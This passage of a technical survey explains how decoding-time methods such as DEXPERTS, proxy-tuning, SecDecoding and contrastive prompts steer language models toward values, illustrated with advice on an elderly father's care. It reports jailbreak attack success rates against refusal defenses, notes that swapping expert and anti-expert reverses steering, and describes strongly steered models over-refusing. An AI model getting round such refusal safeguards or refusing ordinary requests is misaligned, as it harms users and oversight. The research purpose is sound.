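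Much of PPLM's slowness comes from its updates. In the retest, it took about 12 seconds per text for topics, with three updates per token, and 37 seconds for sentiment, with ten, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Llama 2 took about 2 seconds but needed 138 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.5 for PPLM. Madotto and colleagues had already judged PPLM too slow for live conversation in 2020. They replaced bags of words with classifiers, which need no hand-picked words, and used PPLM's output to train small add-ons so that decoding no longer required updates.

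Weighted decoding has a more recent successor that takes its words from labeled texts. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, present SWAI, which measures how much more often each token appears in texts with the wanted attribute than in other texts. It then divides that difference by its standard error, so that rare words do not get high scores by chance:

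score = (log odds in wanted texts − log odds in other texts) / standard error

Suppose "prefer" appears 40 times in 10,000 tokens of respectful advice and 10 times in 10,000 tokens of overbearing advice. The difference in log odds is about 1.39 and the standard error is 0.35. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives a score of 3.9. A word that appears 4 times in the respectful advice and once in the overbearing advice has nearly the same difference but scores only 1.2. At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores.

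An and colleagues tested SWAI on two Llama models from 2024, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, SWAI achieved the requested reading level in 84.5% of texts, compared with 37.1% for prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. Prompting was at a disadvantage because the models were base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions. Three human annotators recognized the intended reading level in 63% to 78% of SWAI's texts, depending on the level.

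The word scores were essential. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they used the scores for advanced texts to write elementary ones, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Accuracy also depended on the size of the bonus. It was 64.7% with a bonus of 1, peaked at 1.5 and fell at 2.

These results show that word lists can still work well on models much better than GPT-2. But reading level and politeness depend largely on word choice, while respect for autonomy depends on who makes the decision. An and colleagues also found that SWAI was 78.3% accurate on toxicity, but they counted toxic text as a success when the target was toxic, so the figure does not measure how well the method detoxifies a model.

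Work on broader values has mostly turned to signals other than word lists. *PALC* (Lee and In, 2026) still adjusts the logits, but a small trained network chooses the adjustments. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) steers toward Schwartz's values by changing activations, based on the differences between responses that strongly express a value and those that do not. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues also steer activations toward Schwartz's ten values. They found that directions taken from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, whereas a list of English words would need to be translated.

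Words can still help find such a direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) built one from the numbers that a model's output layer stores for selected words. The direction favored "Unfortunately" and "Sorry" over "Paris" and "Tokyo", although none of these were among the selected words. In a small test, steering Qwen 2.5-1.5B along it made the model refuse 14 of 15 fake questions and none of 15 real ones. The right steering strength differed from model to model.

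*AntiPaSTO* (2026) needs only two words, "honest" and "dishonest". It inserts them into a template with random sentences to make 800 contrasting pairs of prompts, then learns how to change the model's internal processing from the differences these pairs produce. On Gemma 3 1B (2025), it scored 6.9 times as high as prompting on a measure of steering across 1,360 moral dilemmas. The method uses the two words to prompt a contrast in behavior, and the rest of their meaning comes from the model's training. It does not make the word "honest" itself more likely.

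## Steering with a trained expert and anti-expert

A bag of words gives "decide" the same bonus whether the father or his children are deciding. A pair of small language models can distinguish these cases because they compute their scores from the whole text so far. One model, the expert, is trained on text that respects the value, and the other, the anti-expert, on text that violates it. After "Let him", the expert should give "decide" a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and after "You and your sister should", a lower one. In 2021, Liu and colleagues turned this comparison into a decoding method called DEXPERTS.

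### The DEXPERTS rule

At each step, the base model and the two small models all score the next token, and the decoder combines their logits:

new logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, which turns sums into products. The exponential of the new logit is therefore the exponential of the base logit, multiplied by the expert's exponential over the anti-expert's, raised to the power alpha. For each model, these exponentials differ from the probabilities only by a constant that is the same for every token. The constants disappear when the decoder rescales the results to sum to one, which leaves:

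P_new(token) ∝ P_base(token) × (P_expert(token) / P_anti(token))^α

Suppose the two small models give these probabilities in the care-home example:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | New, α = 1 | New, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| ask | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| insist | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
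| trick | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| force | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At an alpha of 1, the product for "respect" is 0.30 × 4 = 1.20. The five products add up to 1.90, so its new probability is 0.63. At an alpha of 2, the ratio is squared to 16, so the product for "respect" is 4.80 out of a total of 5.89, and its probability is 0.82. Each unwanted word has its own penalty, unlike with a bag of words, so "force" loses a larger share of its probability than "insist" does.

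Stronger steering also reduces variety. "Ask" is a good word that the expert favors two to one, but at an alpha of 2 it is less likely than without steering because "respect" gains probability at its expense. The chance that two separate answers begin with the same word rises from 24% without steering to 48% at an alpha of 1 and 69% at 2. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.34 at an alpha of 1 and 0.70 at 2.

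The subtraction cancels whatever the two small models have in common. If both give "home" a probability of 0.9 after "a care", the ratio is 1 and the base model's score for "home" doesn't change. Shared patterns of grammar, spelling and style from the website the examples came from also cancel. Ideally, only the difference between respectful and disrespectful advice remains, but that requires two corpora that are alike in every other way. For this reason, Liu and colleagues trained their non-toxic expert on comments from the same source as the toxic ones, instead of on polite text from elsewhere.

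### Why unlikely tokens go first

DEXPERTS truncates the base model's distribution before it applies the ratio, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from comparing a large model with a small one. The large model assigned a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ to "NetMessage", a token that made no sense in context, and the small model assigned it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is about 37,500.

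If a token like this appeared in the care-home example with a base probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the same ratio, its product at an alpha of 2 would be 4.2, nearly as high as the 4.8 for "respect". The decoder would then write it about four times in ten, unless truncation had removed it first.

Truncation is based on the base model's probabilities, so it doesn't account for whether the expert's prediction is useful. Expert and anti-expert probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001 have the same effect as 0.40 and 0.10, even though the expert gives the token almost no probability in the first case. *CoGate* (2026), a study of steering for secure code, identifies this as a shared weakness of methods that rely on a ratio or difference. A pair trained on family advice could produce many such ratios in a paragraph about the care home's contract, and the decoder would apply them at full strength.

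### Detoxifying GPT-2

Liu and colleagues tested the rule by steering GPT-2 Large away from toxicity. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. They set alpha to 2 and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored toxicity with Perspective API and measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL.

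The second column of this table is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. The variety score is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| Method | At least one toxic | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
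| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DEXPERTS, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DEXPERTS, small pair | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DEXPERTS, large pair | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

If every prompt carried the same risk, the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 would mean that the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.9% to 0.5%. DEXPERTS achieved this with unusually little loss of fluency. GeDi uses a small model that can generate text conditioned on a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label, and applies Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each candidate token is to belong to non-toxic text. It left more toxicity than DEXPERTS did and raised perplexity far more.

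The non-toxic expert did poorly by itself. It learned to write like a commenter, and its text was less fluent than GPT-2's and nearly as likely to be toxic. The improvement came from contrasting it with the anti-expert, which supports the argument about cancelling.

PPLM, which changes the model's hidden states instead of its logits, had almost no effect on toxicity here. Because it was so slow, Liu and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 prompts and chose its settings using 20, so better settings may exist. It took 25 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.33 for the large DEXPERTS pair and 0.09 for plain GPT-2. The small pair, with 124 million parameters in each model, took 0.19 seconds and reduced toxicity slightly more than the large pair, though with higher perplexity.

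Perspective measures toxicity unreliably, as its errors with identity terms show, so Liu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare continuations. Three workers rated each of 960 pairs. They picked the DEXPERTS text as the less toxic one 10% more often than they picked GPT-2's, and rated the two as equally fluent. They also judged DEXPERTS text less toxic than text from PPLM, GeDi and the further-trained model. The gap with GPT-2 is modest partly because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless, so the two texts in a pair often differ little in toxicity.

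When the large pair steered GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

### Why an anti-expert alone costs more

Examples of bad text are sometimes easier to find than examples of good text. Liu and colleagues therefore tried using the base model as its own expert. The rule then becomes:

new logit = (1 + α) × base logit − α × anti-expert logit

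This reduced toxicity more than any earlier method, but it doubled perplexity and lowered the variety score from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a less effective contrast. GPT-2 learned from web pages and the anti-expert from comments, so the two models differ in all the ways that web pages differ from comments. Steering away from the anti-expert therefore also steers away from ordinary features of informal writing.

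The formula may also explain why variety fell. At an alpha of 2, it cubes the base model's probabilities. If the anti-expert assigns two tokens the same probability and the base model assigns one twice the probability of the other, the steered decoder makes that token eight times as likely as the other.

A second experiment, on positive and negative tone, showed a bigger problem with avoidance. Liu and colleagues trained the two small models on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each. They chose 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative, and tried to make the continuations positive.

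| Method | Positive continuations of negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0% | 29.3 |
| Negative anti-expert only | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| Positive expert alone | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DEXPERTS, large pair | 36.4% | 45.8 |

Using only the anti-expert to steer away from negative text hardly ever produced positive text, because most alternatives to a negative sentence are neutral or negative in some other way. The positive expert alone produced positive text most often, but it tended to write film reviews whatever the subject. Using the expert and anti-expert together produced positive text nearly as often and stayed closer to the subject.

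Advice about the father would probably follow the same pattern. An anti-expert trained on bullying advice might stop the model from writing "force him", but the model could just as easily write about parking as ask what he wants. Getting it to ask requires examples of people asking.

### How much data and how much steering

Training an expert and anti-expert can take little data and compute. Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with training sets of 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments. Fine-tuning took about three minutes on one graphics processor. Toxicity fell to about GeDi's level, and larger training sets reduced it further.

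An advice service could collect 650 respectful answers and 650 overbearing ones in a few weeks, though it might need more for the same effect. Toxic comments often contain words that a small model can learn quickly, but "Tell him afterwards" is disrespectful only in some conversations, and the model would need enough examples to learn which ones.

To choose alpha, Liu and colleagues varied it from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 of the prompts. As alpha increased, toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly, and they chose 2.0 based on this tradeoff. For tone they used 3.2, where further losses of fluency began to bring smaller gains in control. Neither setting would carry over to another human value or another pair of models.

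Steering can remove important content while leaving the text fluent. In a small trial, Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a model that rewrites sentences and steered it toward a positive tone. It turned "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" into "A very nice restaurant", which is positive and grammatical but omits the complaint. A rewrite that "respects autonomy" could likewise omit that the gas was left on in the father's kitchen.

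### Contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning

Li and colleagues later used the same subtraction to improve writing in general rather than to control a particular attribute. They used a large model as the expert and a small one from the same family as the "amateur". Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so text that the large model gives a much higher probability than the small one does tends to be better.

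Contrastive decoding ranks tokens only by the difference between the two models, which can fail when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the difference was almost zero and worse continuations scored higher. DEXPERTS mostly avoids this because it also multiplies each token's score by its probability under the base model. Li and colleagues instead keep only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. When the large model is nearly certain, only one token is left, so the difference no longer affects the choice.

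The tests covered news, Wikipedia articles and stories, and used expert models with 1.5 and 13 billion parameters. Human raters preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling, but the method's text was somewhat less varied, especially in stories.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, went back to the DEXPERTS formula with a broader target. Their expert was Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely, and their anti-expert was the same model before that training. The difference between them approximates what the training changed. Adding it to the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, at an alpha of 1, gave these results:

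| Test | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B Chat | 7B Chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| School math | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 55.9% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% |

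On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the Chat version that Meta had trained directly. By the figures in the table, it closed only about half of the gap in math but did better than that Chat version on open-ended questions. The small Chat model alone already did well on everything except math and multiple choice, so on the other tests the large model added less than one might assume from the 88% average.

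In the proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues steered more strongly toward a broad target by raising alpha from 0.2 to 2.0. The answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4, probably because a strongly steered model more often declines to answer. For the father's family, a high alpha might produce "I cannot give advice about this" instead of better advice.

"Respect" was among the ten tokens whose probability rose most on the truthfulness questions, usually in the phrase "is important to respect". The others came mostly from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth". Instruction training evidently teaches a style as well as better behavior, and proxy-tuning transfers both. An answer could therefore say that it's important to respect a father's wishes and then explain how to get around them.

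Proxy-tuning can work with very little access to a model. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only GPT-3.5's five most likely tokens, so Liu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. However, they had trained the expert on articles retrieved for those same questions, which a real service could not do for questions it had not yet received.

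### Changing the strength as the text goes on

A fixed alpha is a compromise between texts that need strong steering and texts that need none. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes this problem in a setup where a 1.1-billion-parameter safety expert steers Llama 2 13B Chat. A high alpha made the large model less useful, while a low one did not make it safe enough.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, respond by recalculating alpha for every token. Their target is refusal of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They fine-tune a small model on just 36 harmful prompts with refusals and 18 ordinary prompts with normal answers. The fine-tuned model is the expert, and the original small model is the anti-expert. The strength at token *t* is:

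α(*t*) = α_base × (1 − e^(−β*d*)) × e^(−γ(*t* − 1))

Here *d* is the sum of the absolute differences between the two small models' probabilities for a list of "safety tokens", such as "sorry", "cannot" and "sure", leaving out tokens to which both models give very low probability. Wang and colleagues set α_base and β to 10 and γ to 0.05. If *d* is 0.5, alpha starts at 9.9 and falls to 3.7 by the 21st token, even if *d* stays the same. If *d* is 0.001, alpha starts at only 0.1. The decoder therefore steers strongly at the start of an answer to a harmful request and barely changes an answer to a harmless one.

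Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak built from 50 harmful requests. For comparison, they used SafeDecoding, which fine-tunes the target model itself and applies a fixed alpha. They did not tune SafeDecoding extensively, so the comparison may be unfair to it. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Target model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
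| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2 72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

The grading makes these figures hard to interpret. An attack counted as a failure if the answer contained a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as a success otherwise. SecDecoding makes such phrases more likely. An answer that began "Sorry" and then complied would count as safe, and a harmless but confused answer would count as harmful. Wang and colleagues saw the second error with other defenses. SecDecoding also did worse in separate tests with another set of jailbreaks, known as DAN, where 28% to 44% of the attacks still succeeded.

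Adapting alpha did not eliminate the side effects on ordinary answers, which differed between models. Helpfulness, which another language model rated on a five-point scale, fell from 4.38 to 4.27 for Qwen2 7B and from 4.37 to 4.07 for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness barely changed for the Qwen model (57.5% to 56.8%), but fell from 51.9% to 43.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 66.2% to 54.4% for Llama 3 70B.

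Running two extra models slowed Llama 3 70B to about a third of its normal speed. Wang and colleagues recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which the small expert drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Llama 3 70B returned to its normal speed, and Qwen2 72B ran 1.5 times as fast as it did without any defense.

This gate suits values that a model can satisfy by refusing. The family's question about the care home is not a harmful request, so the two small models would assign similar probabilities to "sorry" and "cannot". Alpha would then stay near zero, and the answer "Book the room and tell him afterwards" would pass through unchanged. Adapting the method to autonomy would require another sign that an answer is going wrong, which a short list of tokens cannot provide.

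### Using a model's own earlier version

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) uses two checkpoints from the training of the model being steered. The expert is the model after DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the anti-expert is the same model just before DPO.

DPO training keeps the new model close to the old one, so some old habits survive. In theory, a perfectly trained model gives each answer this probability:

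P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × exp(*r* / β)

Here *r* is the reward, a number for how much people like the answer, and β sets how close the new model must stay to the old one. An answer the old model strongly favored can therefore remain the most likely even if people prefer another. Dividing P_after by P_before leaves only the part that depends on the reward.

Suppose a model gave "insist" a probability of 0.50 and "ask" 0.20 before training, and 0.45 and 0.35 after. Greedy search would still choose "insist". The ratios of new to old probability are 0.9 for "insist" and 1.75 for "ask", so alignment-aware decoding chooses "ask". Like contrastive decoding, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

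Berdoz and colleagues compared the method with four others on six sets of human or model preferences, using four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The method earned the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of preference set and model. The rewards came from reward models, which are trained on preference data to predict which answers people like. For all six sets, the reward model and the steered model were trained on overlapping data, so they may share errors.

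For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, human raters favored alignment-aware decoding over greedy search in only 58.7% of comparisons, compared with 72% for the reward model and 76% for GPT-4. The study included 502 human judgments across four comparisons. If they were split evenly, the result against greedy search would be only borderline statistically significant, but chance would not explain the wins of 71% to 74% against the other three methods.

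The choice of anti-expert mattered. When Berdoz and colleagues subtracted an unrelated small Llama model instead of the earlier version, the average reward on one dataset fell from 19.3 to 13.1 or lower, slightly below greedy search without subtraction. On two other datasets, the unrelated model did about as well as greedy search or somewhat better, but never as well as the earlier version. These results fit the reasoning behind DEXPERTS, since two versions of one model differ in little besides what preference training changed.

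The advantage shrank when DPO updated all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, probably because the training had already removed more of the model's earlier behavior. In that setting, a method closer to the DEXPERTS formula earned a higher reward in three of twelve combinations. Results were also mixed for models trained with PPO, a different algorithm. Running both versions of the model roughly halves the speed on a single graphics processor. The developer also needs the earlier version, which many companies never release.

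### What an expert pair needs

To steer toward a value this way, someone has to find or write a corpus for it. More than a million labeled comments were available for toxicity, and proxy-tuning reuses the training that went into a chat model. Neither provides a target for the father's autonomy. A chat model has learned its developer's mixture of helpfulness, caution and style, and subtracting the untuned model's logits from the chat model's captures that whole mixture.

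A developer who writes a new corpus has to match its two halves. Relatives who want to overrule an elderly parent often mention falls, fires and forgotten medicine. If the overbearing half of the corpus is full of such details and the respectful half is not, the ratio will penalize "stairs" and "gas" along with "force". The steered model would then respect the father's wishes partly by leaving out the dangers. Pairs of answers to the same question that mention the same risks and differ only in who decides would reduce this problem.

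Liu and colleagues note that their formula could include several experts and anti-experts, but did not test this. A second expert and anti-expert pair for security, with its own alpha, might keep the dangers in the answer. However, one pair could raise a token's score while the other lowers it.

The annotators' biases also affect the logits. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or was written by members of racial minorities. An anti-expert trained on labels with the same bias will give minority dialects and mentions of minorities a higher probability than the expert does, so the decoder will produce them less often. A word list would not reveal this, because the bias is spread across millions of weights. Comparing the two models' probabilities on sentences that differ only in a group's name would reveal some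 of it.

The models must also share a vocabulary, since the formula adds logits token by token. If the expert has one token for "autonomy" and the base model splits the word in two, the expert's logit has no counterpart in the base model. The simplest solution is to use three models from one family. When Wang and colleagues paired Llama experts with Qwen targets, they converted each expert token to text, split it again with the target's tokenizer and divided its probability among the resulting pieces. At most 14% of attacks succeeded in any test, but the two families sometimes favored different refusals, which could cancel each other out. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the mismatch by combining predictions byte by byte instead of token by token. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair improved Llama 3.1 8B, which uses a different vocabulary,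 and the steered model also outperformed the small tuned model alone.

Finally, the same arithmetic can push either way, because swapping the expert and the anti-expert reverses the steering.

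## Steering with two contrasting prompts

A single unchanged model can act as both expert and anti-expert. It scores the same text under two prompts, one describing the desired behavior and one describing its opposite, and the decoder uses the difference between the scores to adjust the logits. This method doesn't require collecting a corpus or training a small model, and the vocabularies always match because every score comes from the same model.

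### One model under several prompts

For each token, the decoder takes four steps:

1. It places an ordinary prompt, the positive prompt and the negative prompt before separate copies of the question and the answer so far.
2. It runs the model on each copy, which gives three sets of logits.
3. It subtracts the negative logits from the positive ones, multiplies the difference by alpha and adds the result to the ordinary logits.
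4. It chooses a token and appends it to all three copies.

Step 4 keeps the copies identical apart from their prompts. If each copy continued with its own token, the decoder would soon be comparing scores for unrelated sentences.

Three runs per token are expensive, so several methods drop the ordinary prompt and start from the positive one. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) gives this rule:

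new logit = positive logit + α × (positive logit − negative logit)

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) subtracts half of each token's logit under the negative prompt from its logit under the positive prompt. This ranks tokens the same way as the rule above with an alpha of 1, but every score is half as large, as if the temperature were 2. Greedy search would choose the same token, but sampling would be more random. On three Llama models, PromptCD took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

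Bi and colleagues also show why a positive prompt alone can fail. They tested whether Llama 2 7B Chat would follow a false statement that the official language of France is English. A positive prompt raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" was still higher at 17.6. If a negative prompt gave the two words their original logits, 12.2 and 19.3, subtracting half of these from the positive-prompt logits would leave 11.0 for "English" and 7.9 for "French", so the decoder would follow the false statement. In the care-home example, a positive prompt could likewise make "ask" more likely without making it the most likely word.

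### A pair of prompts for autonomy

Like the two halves of a training corpus, a good pair of prompts matches in length, subject and tone, and differs only in the value. This pair differs in who decides:

- Positive: "You advise families about an elderly parent's care. Explain the risks of each option. Leave the final decision with the parent, and suggest how to find out what the parent wants."
- Negative: "You advise families about an elderly parent's care. Explain the risks of each option. Leave the final decision with the family, and suggest how to bring the parent round to it."

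Both prompts ask for the risks, so the subtraction should have little effect on "stairs" and "gas".

### Steering away from toxic language

In a bachelor's thesis, Trache tested prompt pairs on Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair targeted one kind of toxic language, and a profile inferred from the user's ratings determined which pair to use. Trache compared steering with both prompts against steering away from the negative prompt alone, at seven strengths from 0.25 to 2.2. Each setting used 240 prompts and several random seeds.

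The main measure was the distance between the model's answer and the answer the user had accepted, averaged over six Perspective scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Unsteered | Both prompts | Negative prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in distance, α = 0.25 | – | 8.65% worse | 15.28% worse |
| Change in distance, α = 2.2 | – | 12.65% better | 9.58% better |
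| MMLU accuracy, α = 2.2 | 70.60% | 70.22% | 68.48% |
| Perplexity, α = 2.2 | 3.226 | 2.96 | 3.321 |

As with DEXPERTS, steering away from bad text had a larger downside when nothing indicated what to write instead. The three-point gap in distance is less certain because results varied considerably between seeds. One run with the negative prompt alone improved by 23.37%.

A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee a better answer. One user asked why fat people are so lazy, and accepted an answer that rejected the stereotype and explained what affects weight. The unsteered model rejected the premise in two short sentences. With both prompts, it replied, "I'm not sure why people may have that perception", and added that everyone is different. By this measure, the vaguer reply is a 78% improvement, although the distance fell only from 0.015 to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The positive prompt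 may have encouraged the vagueness, because it described a "careful" assistant, a word with no counterpart in the negative prompt.

Trache suggests that weak steering made results worse because the signal could not overcome the model's usual preferences. That would explain little or no change, but not a decline. The perplexity results also count against this explanation. Perplexity fell from 3.226 without steering to about 2.72 with weak steering from both prompts, a bigger change than at the highest strength, so the text had evidently changed considerably at an alpha of 0.25.

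The formula may be partly responsible for the result with the negative prompt alone. At this strength, it multiplies the base logits by 1.25, which makes sampling more predictable. The formula with both prompts does not do this. A difference between the programs that generated the unsteered and steered answers could explain both results. Trache did not run the steering program at an alpha of 0, reasoning that this would be equivalent to the base model.

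Such a run would be a simple test. If its results were close to those at an alpha of 0.25, steering with both prompts would have cut the distance by about 20% instead of 12.65%. It would also have raised perplexity from 2.72 to 2.96, as stronger steering usually does.

### Tuning the two prompts for safety

In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to improve a handwritten pair of prompts. Their method, adversarial contrastive decoding, converts each prompt into the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, then adjusts those numbers, so the finished prompts no longer correspond to words. The algorithm uses 600 sample answers to tune the positive prompt to produce refusals of harmful requests and the negative prompt to produce compliance. This tuning takes a few minutes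 per model and doesn't change the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests. With a handwritten safe prompt and no contrast, 71.4% of answers were harmless. Subtracting the model's logits under a handwritten opposite prompt raised this to 84.4%, and the tuned pair of prompts reached 92.4%. But subtracting the model's logits with no system prompt gave 85.4%, so the handwritten description of a harmful assistant brought no benefit over using no system prompt.

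The handwritten opposite prompt partly explains this. Zhang and colleagues made it by replacing words in the safe prompt with antonyms, which turned a "helpful, respectful and honest" assistant into a "helpless, threatful and harmful" one. Helplessness is the wrong trait to steer away from when the problem is that the assistant helps with crimes.

They also tried different combinations of prompts on two models without safety training. These are the average shares of harmless answers over three of the sets:

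| Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | None | 88% | 91% |
| Handwritten | Handwritten | 82% | 86% |
| Handwritten | Tuned | 84% | 90% |
| Tuned | None | 79% | 97% |
| Tuned | Handwritten | 88% | 98% |
| Tuned | Tuned | 95% | 99% |
| None | Tuned | 17% | 17% |

Tuning the positive prompt in the handwritten pair helped more than tuning the negative one. Without a positive prompt, even the tuned negative prompt was nearly useless. The unprompted model already complied with most harmful requests, so adding the negative prompt created little difference to amplify. An adviser that usually sides with the family would have the same problem, so a developer should probably improve the description of respectful advice before the description of bullying.

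### Helpfulness, honesty and humor

Trache's prompts target toxic language, and Zhang and colleagues' prompts target safety. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) chose broader aims in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*. Their method, multi-objective contrastive alignment (MCA), targets helpfulness, harmlessness and humor.

MCA derives its prompts from a reward model for each aim. A language model writes several answers to a question, and the reward model picks the best and worst. The language model then uses these as examples to write even better and even worse answers. After three rounds, a language model compares the best and worst answers and writes a prompt to encourage each kind.

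In one experiment, Fu and colleagues used the same negative prompt for all three aims. It told the assistant to give the bare minimum of information, encourage crime and sound monotone. Brevity had come to serve as the opposite of helpfulness, probably because the helpfulness reward favored long answers. The correlation between reward and length grew with each round, so Fu and colleagues stopped after three.

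Users set a weight *w* for each aim, and the decoder combines the ratios:

P_new(token) ∝ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × P(token under positive prompt *i*) / P(token under negative prompt *i*)

When every aim shares the same negative prompt, the weights affect only the mix of positive prompts. A user who asks only for humor therefore still gets text steered away from the brevity and crime described in the negative prompt.

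When steering toward one aim at a time, MCA raised Llama 2 7B's helpfulness reward from 0.47 to 1.03 and its harmlessness reward from −0.17 to −0.03 on one dataset. On another dataset, harmlessness did not improve. The method uses reward models both to build the prompts and to grade the results, and these models agreed with human preferences in only 73% to 78% of cases.

The weights did not reliably produce sensible compromises. When asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick, the model replied "Hi there." at a harmlessness weight of 0.9 and described an attack at a helpfulness weight of 0.9. When asked for a baseball player's home address, another model named only a state at a harmlessness weight of 0.9 but gave a street address when the weights were equal. Equal weights on autonomy and security could similarly produce advice that serves one value and ignores the other.

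PromptCD also has aims beyond safety, although Bi and colleagues test each one narrowly. Helpfulness means following a supplied text that contradicts what the model has learned, and honesty means factual accuracy. The table shows results without PromptCD and with it, plus the best result from a prompt alone for helpfulness:

| Model | Followed the text: no added prompt / best prompt / PromptCD | Truthful choices: without / with | Attacks blocked: without / with |
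|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% / 75% / 76% | 34% / 43% | 41% / 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% / 74% / 73% | 32% / 49% | 12% / 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% / 73% / 86% | 49% / 51% | 10% / 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% / 83% / 90% | 47% / 55% | 18% / 76% |

Both Llama models followed the text about as often with a good prompt alone as with PromptCD. The safety test did not compare PromptCD with a positive prompt alone, so the large gains there may come mostly from that prompt. Doing well on the honesty test would not protect the father either, because "Book the room and tell him afterwards" contains no factual error.

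### Choosing the opposite of autonomy

None of these methods targets autonomy, whose opposite is less obvious than that of safety. It could be coercion, where the family overrules the father, or neglect, where the family leaves him to cope alone. On Schwartz's circle, the opposing value is security. Suppose the model gives these probabilities to the next word after "You should":

| Next word | Ordinary prompt | Autonomy | Coercion | Neglect | Security |
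|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask (what he wants) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| leave (him to it) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| check (the stairs) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| force (him to move) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With autonomy as the positive prompt and an alpha of 1, each choice of negative prompt gives a different result:

| Next word | Against coercion | Against neglect | Against security | Against coercion and neglect |
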